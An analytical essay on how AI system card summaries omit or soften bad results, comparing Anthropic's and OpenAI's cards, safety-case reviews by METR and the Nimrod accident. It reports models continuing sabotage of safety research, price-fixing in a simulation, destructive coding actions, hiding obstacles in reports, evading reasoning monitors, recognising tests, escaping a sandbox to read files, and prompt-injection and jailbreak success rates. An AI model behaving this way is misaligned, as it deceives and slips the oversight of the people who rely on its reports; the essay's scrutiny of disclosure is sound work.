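The main result under the first heading is that the classifier correctly flagged only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected than abuse of other children.

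In the article, Mitchell and four co-authors credit OpenAI with making the disparity visible, and think it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They had called for cards like this before, so their support is no surprise. They welcome this one because an organisation that knows how well a classifier works can decide how sensitive to make it and when to have a person check the result.

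OpenAI's candour could still count against it, because other makers of these classifiers don't publish model cards and outsiders can't tell whether those classifiers do better. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to publishing such results.

The article appeared eight days after the card, so at least some expert readers found the bad result quickly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a busy engineer at a small company would find it too.

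### Short cards against longer documents

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one. The short card also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. That isn't necessarily a fault, since people who have seen less evidence should be less sure. The finding on understanding is based on readers' impressions of the cards, which are weak evidence of what they learned, as with the layered privacy notices.

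Bogucka and colleagues gave people a task to do with the document. They invented two AI systems for a supermarket, one that let customers pay by face recognition and one that read licence plates in the car park. For each system they wrote a full impact assessment report and a card. The card showed the system's legal risk category in a corner, then listed its benefits, its risks with a remedy beside each, and technical details.

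The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email of 50 to 250 words about each system. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to the company that had installed it, either thanking the company or asking it to remove the system.

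| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Email quality with report (1–5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with card (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Usability of report (0–100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card (0–100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

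Emails were much better with the card than with the report. With the report, the average email from the public scored just under 2, which the scoring guide calls "fair". Such an email might mention one risk without connecting it to how the system would work in the shop. With the card, the average was close to 3, or "good". People also made more arguments with the card, although the rise was small for compliance experts (2.95 to 3.26).

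The scoring guide may have favoured the card. To earn a 3, an email needed a clear recommendation, at least two risks and at least two remedies tied to them. The card listed risks and remedies side by side, so a reader could meet much of that standard by copying two rows. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, but phrases borrowed from the card could have revealed it. The guide did reward reasoning at the top of the scale. One email that earned a 5 argued that up-to-date security patches were not enough to protect customers' biometric data.

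The scores also measured how well people argued rather than whether they were right. Emails against a system averaged 3.00 and emails in favour averaged 3.01. This is a fair way to score advice on a question with no agreed answer, but it means the card could have raised every score without improving any decisions.

The experiment compared two ways of presenting the same facts, the card and a more descriptive report. A summary of a system card, by contrast, has to leave most of the facts out. The researchers may have wanted their card to do better than the report, but they weren't selling the face-recognition checkout, so they had no reason to make it look safe, and they displayed its "high risk" category prominently. A company launching such a product would have an incentive to make it look safe.

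Some participants wondered what the card left out. One developer found it a little simple and suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". People with more AI expertise were less likely to prefer the card, as were people who advised against a system, perhaps because they wanted more detail to back up their objection. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace full reports where readers need comprehensive evidence.

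*RiskRAG* describes a tool that addresses the blank and copied risk sections. It searches the 2,672 original risk sections and 649 reports of real AI incidents for those relevant to a given model. A language model then drafts a report that groups the risks by how someone might use the given model and suggests ways to reduce them.

In the first test, 50 developers had to argue for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for the task. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two similar models for work in the media industry. With RiskRAG, all three groups explained their choices better and decided more cautiously.

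As with the drug facts box, some of this improvement probably came from supplying information that ordinary cards lack. Extra caution is an improvement only if the models deserved it. RiskRAG has the advantage of not depending on a developer's willingness to write about its own model's faults, but it draws on what has gone wrong with other models. For Heron 2, the invented model from earlier, it might list dosing errors as a risk but couldn't report that they had tripled.

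The two studies share several authors from Nokia Bell Labs, and each tested a format its own team had designed. Independent researchers would need to repeat the experiments before anyone could be confident about the size of the gains.

### Labels and the systems people choose

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label helps people avoid bad AI systems. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin image showed cancer. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

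Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems did well in tests but badly in use because of flaws in their training data. So the score was true but made some bad systems look good.

The first two columns of figures give the share of delegated decisions that went to a bad system. The last column gives the share expected if someone picked at random among the high-scoring systems.

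| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | With accuracy score | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

The score helped a lot when most systems were good and very little when most were bad. Erlei and colleagues attribute part of this to readers, estimating that they chose bad systems 15 percentage points too often in the middle case and 55 points too often in the worst. This seems too harsh. When nine systems were bad, three of them had high scores, as did the one good system. Someone who always chose a high-scoring system would still have picked a bad one three times out of four.

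The clearer mistake in that market was to delegate at all. People delegated about a third of their decisions, although they would have done better to answer for themselves. Seeing the accuracy score changed which systems people picked, but it had no measurable effect on how often they delegated in any of the three markets.

Another 30 people faced the market with nine bad systems but also saw a data-quality score. Only 7.7% of their delegated decisions went to a bad system, so adding this score helped far more than better use of the first number could have. But even a complete and honest label doesn't guarantee good choices. These people delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could easily identify a system that was right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than they could have.

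In a real market, a seller whose system had a high accuracy score but poor training data would advertise the score and not mention the data. Buyers would also know less than the participants, who knew how often bad systems had high scores.

Patients may not look for the second kind of information even when it is available. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports two experiments in which 340 US patients read labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In one, they picked the device they would trust more from each of 16 pairs of labels. A mention of regulatory approval raised a device's chance of being picked by 19.3 percentage points, at least as much as high rather than low accuracy did (16.6 points).

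External validation, which usually means testing a system on data from outside the group that built it, added only 2.8 points. That is worrying because such tests are one of the few ways to catch a system that does well in its maker's own trials but fails elsewhere. It made no measurable difference whether the label described proactive or reactive safety checks.

Relying on regulatory approval can be sensible, since a regulator has usually examined more evidence than a patient could. But most AI models for general use have no such approval, and their developers can offer other reassurances that are easier to earn. Patients who were better at reading health information gave accuracy about twice as much weight as other patients did (22.0 points against 11.1), which fits the medical evidence that expertise partly protects readers.

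Several items, including approval and expert endorsement, appeared on the labels only when they were favorable. No patient saw a label for a device that a regulator had turned down. In the second experiment, 84% of the answers were that the label was easy to understand, but the researchers didn't ask patients any factual questions about what they had read.

### Asking about the worst result

None of these experiments gave readers a developer's own summary and then asked them about the worst result in the full document. Crisan and colleagues came closest in their choice of text, using a standard card taken almost word for word from a real one. They interviewed 30 people about what was useful or confusing, and specialists complained of jargon and a lack of guidance. One asked for analysis that would "help me understand why this matters". The interviews are useful for improving cards, but they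 can't show how many readers would miss a bad result.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Suppose the maker of Heron 2 publishes a launch post, a two-page executive summary and a 200-page system card. Researchers could give one group the post, another the summary and a third the card's chapter on medical questions. They would then ask everyone whether Heron 2 makes more or fewer dosing errors than Heron 1, and by how many. If 70% of the people who read the chapter answered correctly and only 50% of those who read the post did, the difference would be an estimate of how much less the post informs its readers about dosing errors.

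The answers would be easy to mark because the question is only about what the company reported. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size, which is slightly fewer people in total than Erlei and colleagues recruited. The researchers would have to choose the question from the full document before looking at the post. Otherwise, they might pick a result they already knew the post had left out.

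## The system cards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with their summaries

Anyone can compare a system card with its summaries to check which bad results the summaries include, but we won't know how many readers would miss a bad result in a real card until someone tests them. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good place to start because it has several summaries. Anthropic put a two-page executive summary at the front and shorter summaries inside some chapters, and published a launch post the same day.

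Most of the safety tests used Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Anthropic compared it mainly with two predecessors: Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and Opus 4.8, which had been its most capable model on general release.

| Finding | Executive summary | Chapter summary | Body of the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through web pages | Not mentioned | "Our most robust generally-available model" | 6.5% of attacks succeeded, against 2.0% and 0.5% for the predecessors (p. 97) |
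| Continuing to undermine safety research | Not mentioned | Continues such actions "more readily" | 14% of the time, against 1–2% for earlier models (p. 130) |
| Price-fixing in a simulated business | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The only one of three models to start it (p. 132) |
| Reckless or destructive actions | "Sometimes still" happen | "Somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8" | "An apparent regression", with larger impact (p. 132) |
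| Suicide and self-harm | "Some regressions", largely fixed in Anthropic's own app | None | 58% appropriate responses without the fix, against 70% and 61% for the predecessors (p. 79) |
| Help with novel biological weapons | Below the threshold, but "a much less clear judgment" | The same, with risk "higher than for any previous model" | Teams without specialists did better than teams with them in a related exercise (p. 23) |

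These are selected bad results, so the number of omissions is no measure of the summary as a whole.

### Attacks hidden in web pages

An AI *agent* carries out tasks for its user, such as sorting email or booking travel. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an email might include an instruction to send a company's private messages to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

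In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its two predecessors in this area and gives three examples. The card contains a fourth test, on agents that use a web browser:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the executive summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark: chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes, as the best result yet |
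| Coding: share of attempts that succeeded | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% | Yes, as "in between" |
| Computer use: share of attempts that succeeded | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% | Yes, as "in between" |
| Web browsing: share of attempts that succeeded | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |

The last three rows are for models with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

The benchmark result from the AI security company Gray Swan is accurate but shows little about progress. An attacker with a single attempt had a 0.1% chance of success against each of the three models, and Anthropic acknowledges in the body of the card that its models have been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The browser test showed much larger differences between the models. Professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 simulated settings, and succeeded at least once in 25 settings against Mythos 5, 8 against Mythos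 Preview and 5 against Opus 4.8.

The problem was mostly in the safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, but the existing safeguards protected Opus 4.8 far better. Anthropic then developed updated safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in the test. It planned to deploy them but had not done so when it published the card.

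Six pages before these figures, Anthropic calls Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against prompt injection. That may be fair overall, since Fable 5's underlying model did much better than Opus 4.8 in the coding and computer use tests. Fable 5's extra safeguards might also have blocked some of the attacks that worked on Mythos 5. But a company choosing a web-browsing agent would probably conclude from this sentence that Fable 5 was safer, and the browser test suggested the opposite. Real attackers usually get less practice and fewer attempts than these testers, so the rates overstate the everyday danger, but they are still useful for comparing models.

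The executive summary could also mislead readers about how often Mythos 5 complies with harmful coding requests. Anthropic says there that Mythos 5 scores between its predecessors on "coding and computer-use safety tests". It probably meant only the prompt injection tests, but a reader could easily assume that the claim covers harmful requests too, where Mythos 5 did worse than both predecessors. Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 such requests, such as writing malicious software, and ran each ten times. Mythos 5 failed to refuse 9.75% of the time, compared with a little under 5% for each predecessor. In the body of the system card, Anthropic describes this doubling as complying "slightly more frequently". Mythos 5 also had the best record of helping with legitimate security work, and Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards should catch many of the harmful requests.

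### Continuing what another hand began

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether Mythos 5 would undermine AI safety research while assisting with it. The model never did so when it started from scratch. In a second version of the test, the institute gave it a record in which it appeared to have already begun undermining the research. Mythos 5 actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

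The Institute cautioned that a model may never find itself in such a position in real use, and that the test covered only one kind of misbehaviour. It still called the increase noteworthy because a model could reach that position by other routes, such as a small misstep that grows or a misunderstanding about what the user wants. A model that had gone wrong might also be able to draw other copies into continuing its work. When Mythos 5 did continue, its reasoning failed to match what it did openly in 69% of the cases where the record included reasoning. Mythos Preview's figure was almost the same and Opus 4.8's was zero, but those models continued so rarely that their figures probably rest on few cases.

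The chapter summary says only that the model will "more readily" continue misaligned actions, although the difference is at least sevenfold. Anthropic adds that it doesn't find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". Anthropic may be right, but a reader who sees its judgment without the 14% figure can't weigh it against the Institute's more worried judgment.

The executive summary leaves out the whole test, so it omits a favourable result as well as unfavourable ones. Mythos 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of Mythos Preview, the best of the older models. The summary's main claim is that Mythos 5 is "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview", which matches Anthropic's automated audit. But an average over the audit's roughly 1,450 scenarios can stay the same while one rare behaviour gets much worse.

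Both summaries omit a second outside test. Andon Labs, which runs AI agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5 compete at selling from vending machines against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned the agents that only the most profitable would keep operating. Fable 5 was the only one to start fixing prices. It called this "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway, although it refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs reported a partial regression from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's executive summary does mention the general pattern that the model is sometimes aware that its actions are transgressive.

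### Words that weaken on the way up

Other findings appear in the executive summary in milder words. To study destructive behaviour, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something like deleting files without permission, rewound them to just before that point, and let different models continue. Mythos 5 behaved destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its mistakes did more damage, for instance by changing a shared database rather than code on one machine. Such behaviour was rare, though, at 1–2% of sessions in a test designed to provoke it. According to the executive summary, Mythos 5 "does sometimes still" act this way. The word "still" suggests that nothing has changed, so readers don't learn that the problem got worse.

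The choice of words matters even more for reasoning that the model doesn't put into words. Mythos 5 occasionally reasons about how a grader might score its work, which researchers can detect by examining the activity inside the model. Anthropic writes in the executive summary that awareness of tests and reasoning about grading are "not always verbalized", but in the chapter summary that the model "almost never explicitly verbalizes" its reasoning about graders. Both can be true, especially since the first phrase also covers awareness of tests, which the model does sometimes mention. But most people would take "not always" to mean "usually". Someone deciding how far to rely on reading a model's reasoning would want to know that it almost never mentions graders.

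The same thing happened, more mildly, with the reasoning text itself. The executive summary describes it as "somewhat denser". In the chapter summary, Anthropic says that a few passages are almost completely illegible. Further on, it describes a card puzzle used in training where the reasoning became incomprehensible in most of the long attempts, though this was the most extreme case it found.

### Bad news that reached the top

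Anthropic reported two serious regressions in the executive summary, one of them in handling suicide and self-harm. In long simulated conversations, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 61% for Opus 4.8. The margins of error were 10 to 14 points, so chance could explain the gaps, but the experts who read the conversations also thought Fable 5 was slightly weaker.

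Anthropic writes in the summary that it largely dealt with the problem in claude.ai, its own app, by updating the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. With those instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. So claude.ai users have good reason to find the summary reassuring. But a company that builds a wellbeing app on Fable 5 doesn't get those instructions and has to write its own. Its developers need the 58% figure, which doesn't appear until page 79.

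The other regression was in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but it was much less sure than with earlier models. One reason for the doubt was a harmless exercise in protecting rice from disease, in which two of the three teams without plant-disease specialists beat all three teams that had one. The executive summary includes both the judgment and the doubt, and adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It omits Anthropic's later warning that a determined state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

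The launch post also mentions the biology concern, probably because customers would otherwise have wondered why Fable 5 passed most of their biology questions to an older model. In the same post, Anthropic admits that the UK Institute had made progress towards a universal *jailbreak*, a single method for getting past the cybersecurity safeguards. But it leaves out the browser results, the continuation test and the self-harm regression.

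### A critic's summary

According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a news item from the Norwegian research centre Simula about a longer report, the safety regressions are the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The card does report the regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

This fits the browser and continuation results well. It fits self-harm less well, because Anthropic used the word "regressions" in the executive summary itself.

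The news item has the same kind of fault. It states that Mythos 5 is "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older models. The figure compares 14% with Mythos Preview's 2%, and it applies only when testers start the model off compromising the research. Readers would naturally think that Mythos 5 sabotages research on its own initiative, which it never did in the Institute's test. The item also describes the finding as the model working against attempts to test its own behaviour, but the test examined its work as a research assistant.

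Simula's news item also leaves out qualifications in its other two examples. It describes the model and its safeguards as less effective against prompt injection, but Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on three of the four tests. It reports a decline in handling self-harm without mentioning that Fable 5 outscored Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own app. Simula had no model to sell, so a summary can evidently be one-sided without a commercial motive.

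Simula also complains about a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. This is probably the original version of Fable 5's limits on helping people develop advanced AI. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the limits so that an Opus model answers such requests and Anthropic's apps notify the user. The launch post partly supports the complaint, because it lists three subjects that trigger the new safeguards but leaves out these limits, which the card lists as a fourth. The limits are most likely to affect AI developers, who might well have wanted to know about them before paying for access.

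### Whether Anthropic's choices were fair

Much can be said in Anthropic's defense. A two-page summary can't include everything in a card of more than 300 pages, and the body of the card gives the bad results with their numbers. It also includes the Institute's conclusions at length, even the most critical ones. A company determined to hide bad news would be unlikely to mention self-harm and biological weapons in the first two pages. The continuation test starts from an artificial situation, and it is unclear what that means for real use. For browser attacks, Anthropic had already found a fix that worked in testing.

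Omitting the browser-attack result is still hard to defend. The fix wasn't in place when people were deciding whether to use the model, and the summary had room for the result. Anthropic used about 20 words there on the Gray Swan benchmark, and a sentence of similar length would have been more useful: "In web browsing, attacks succeeded more often than against either predecessor, and a fix is not yet deployed." Leaving out the continuation test is easier to justify in a two-page summary for customers, but safety researchers and regulators also read it.

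Anthropic had its model Mythos Preview check the alignment chapter for omissions. It gave the model access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether a near-final draft was a fair account of them. The model replied that the chapter included every substantive concern it had found, with numbers. It added that staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements, a point the chapter doesn't explain.

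Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly warmer in tone than the model's list of concerns seemed to merit, so the reviewer's summary, too, was rosier than its notes. The check compared the chapter with the discussions behind it, rather than the executive summary with the card. Comparing the summary with the card would have been easier, since both are finished texts, and would probably have revealed the browser result.

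### A raised risk rating in September

Anthropic reported one important change much better in its next system card, for Fable 5.1. In the executive summary, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and repeats both the change and the reason for it from its August risk report.

The words "rather than very low" matter because the original June summary had mistakenly listed the risk as "low". A reader of that version who saw only "low" in September would have thought nothing had changed.

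The September summary is about three pages long and lists more problems than June's. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. During an outside test, the model used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic calls its ability to control what it writes in its reasoning "weak evidence" that it may be harder to monitor. The model tried to work around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

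The summary is still vague in places. Anthropic writes that in longer conversations Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, "with some differences". According to the body of the card, one difference is that safe responses to conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% to 73%, measured on Fable 5.1 without claude.ai's instructions. With the instructions, they fell only from 92% to 89%. As in June, the summary's account of prompt injection gives a best-ever result on an outside benchmark and doesn't mention browsing.

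### OpenAI's posts and cards

OpenAI's recent launch posts handle bad news in both ways. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model and cited a test based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The test measured how often a model oversteps its permitted limits when it faces a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

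The meaning of a zero result depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test and how closely the test resembled the model's training. A model that passes 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. In the clarification it added to the card six days later, OpenAI also explained how this kind of test relates to the model's training and to the incident. A customer who read the launch post on the first day would have seen the zero result without that explanation.

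The card's separate safety overview has a similar slant in places, though it does report that the model had more control over its written reasoning. In the overview's last point, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's November post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is franker. It has seven headings, including one on safety and alignment. OpenAI reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This matters a lot to anyone who gives a model a long task and relies on its account of what it did. OpenAI adds that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

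OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on the problem, titled "Blocker Deception". The card also includes worse findings about oversight, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026): Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These findings are probably less immediately useful to a customer than the one about missing files, but they affect how much the customer should trust the favourable results. If a model is better at recognising tests, the same score is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. So anyone who reads that Astra is about as aligned as its predecessor needs to know about both findings.

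The card's risk ratings raise a similar issue. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research. The launch post has a heading for cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement, although headings are only a rough guide to what a post covers.

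As with Simula's news item, a number was repeated without its context. The technology site The New Stack reported that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026) points out in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* that the site's headline doesn't identify what Astra is being compared with. The headline also gives no starting rate. A rise from 1% to 2% might hardly matter to a programmer, while a rise from 30% to 60% would make the model's reports close to useless. Owen's advice to run the tests and read the changes yourself is sensible in either case.

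At both companies, the regressions that reached the summaries tended to come with a remedy. Anthropic had new instructions for self-harm and new safeguards for biology, and OpenAI had made changes in Codex. Perhaps people find it easier to report a problem when they can also report what they did about it. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, though, and the browser result is an exception, since Anthropic left that problem out even though a remedy was almost ready. Readers should also check where each remedy applies. The self-harm instructions protect users of claude.ai and the Codex instructions protect users of Codex, so a business that uses either model through its own software may get the regression without the fix.

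### Google's shorter cards

This comparison is harder with Google, because to trace a regression in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reader must first piece together its card, the separate safety report and the older card that lists the limitations. When Simula compared the three companies' cards, it credited Anthropic with giving the most information on how its models compare with rivals and on whether test answers had leaked into the training data. Anthropic's executive summary is easy to criticise partly because the full card contains the numbers critics need.

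## Safety-case summaries for the Nimrod aircraft and for Claude

A system card mostly reports test results. In a safety case, a developer uses such results to argue for a conclusion, for example that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. The summary of a safety case, like the abstract of a trial, can accurately repeat a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

### How a safety case is built

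A safety case has three parts. The *claim* is the conclusion people are meant to accept, the *evidence* is the measurements and observations, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the maker of Heron 2 claims that fewer than 5 in 1,000 dose questions will end with a patient getting the wrong dose. In the maker's tests, 6% of the model's answers about doses were wrong. In a trial, pharmacists who checked the answers caught 95% of the errors. The maker argues that pharmacists will therefore miss 5% of the wrong answers, or 3 in every 1,000 answers overall.

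Both measurements may be correct, but pharmacists probably check more carefully in a trial than at the end of a long shift. If tired pharmacists catch only 80% of the errors, 12 wrong doses in 1,000 get through and the claim is false. Nobody would find this problem by checking the test results for mistakes, because the problem is in the argument based on those results.

A hospital manager who has to decide whether to approve Heron 2 needs a yes-or-no answer, and probably has neither the time nor the training to check each step. So the manager reads the top claim and relies on somebody else to have checked the rest, which works well if somebody has.

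### The Nimrod handover

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes of the accident. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the defence company BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and another defence company, QinetiQ, advised them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that they worked on it between 2001 and 2005, long after the aircraft had entered service, at a cost of £400,000.

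BAE left some of the hazards in the case "open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and others "unclassified", meaning nobody had rated how serious they were. For many of these hazards, it recommended only "further work".

BAE then met its customer in 2004 to hand over the work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reports Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had properly completed the task and that they could sign it off. He also found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open or unclassified, and that the people it met were "lulled into a false sense of security".

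The summary stopped matching the evidence at that handover, when BAE presented its unfinished analysis as finished. BAE didn't need to falsify any hazard entry to do this.

Either the ministry's team or QinetiQ could have asked how many hazards were still open and refused to sign until BAE gave a number. QinetiQ was on the project solely to give an independent view. Another chance to notice the problem came in November 2004, when a duct ruptured in a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

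An honest handover might not have saved XV230. The safety case had also failed to identify some of the aircraft's dangers, so a complete list of open hazards wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to the pipe. But the ministry would have known that the work was unfinished, and so would have had a reason to keep looking.

Haddon-Cave held three BAE managers primarily responsible for these failures. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it deeply regretted the deaths and had learnt from "the mistakes made in the 2001 safety review". "Mistakes" is a mild word for what Haddon-Cave described as deliberate. He also blamed more than one company. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called the loss "an accident waiting to happen" with deeper causes in organisation and management.

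Haddon-Cave criticised a military culture of "paper safety", in which people produced safety documents without making aircraft safer. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles that the Review proposed for better safety cases, including that they should be succinct, be easy to understand and use few documents. The person who signs off a short case might read it, and would then depend less on what the contractor says in a meeting. The risk reports that AI companies publish, however, are getting longer.

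### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, and outsiders have checked the reasoning in some of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's rating each time, but had increasing doubts about the support for it:

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the support for it |
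|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Adequate overall, with some possibly overconfident conclusions |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several weak supporting claims |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Inadequate |

Here, *sabotage* means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant a weakness in code or distort the results of safety research.

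Anthropic wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, including some on how it trains its models and filters their training data. METR, which saw the full text, found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked where they were (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

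Some of the missing information did affect the conclusion. To judge whether Opus 4 could carry out sabotage, METR wanted to know how much more capable it was than an earlier model, but Anthropic had redacted the answer. METR thought this was reasonable but asked Anthropic to tell readers what kind of information it had removed. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the extra computing power behind Opus 4. Readers still couldn't check the estimate, but they knew that someone outside the company had seen it.

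An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. This is a good reason to have a review before publication rather than after.

METR's review also has a small inconsistency between its executive summary, where METR agrees that the risk is "low", and its body, where METR agrees that the risk is "very low". Anthropic later had to correct a flaw of this kind in its Fable 5 system card.

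By March 2026, METR had more doubts. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. But Anthropic's case rested on four general claims, and METR was uncertain about one of them, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR worried that the model could recognise the tests, which had already missed some misbehaviour, though none of it was severe. Someone who read only "very low but not negligible" would not have known that METR was uncertain about one of the four claims.

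METR also learned things in private correspondence that made it more cautious. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded power-seeking, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. A basic manual check suggested that these were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task. The problems probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of this than it was, which reassured METR somewhat, but they also made METR slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

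METR would have been less confident in the rating if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is some evidence of safety, but not much when the danger is rare. Nimrods, for example, had been flying for more than 30 years when XV230 caught fire.

### The survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the first of its regular risk reports, came out in February 2026 and covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. In its executive summary, three of the four ratings carry a qualification, such as "with substantial uncertainty". Only the risk from automated research and development (R&D) is rated simply "very low". This is the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it would upset the balance of power between countries, or give a model with dangerous goals the means to do enormous harm.

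The section behind this rating is five pages long. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that the risk was therefore very low.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer establish the first step. On most tasks in one set, Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

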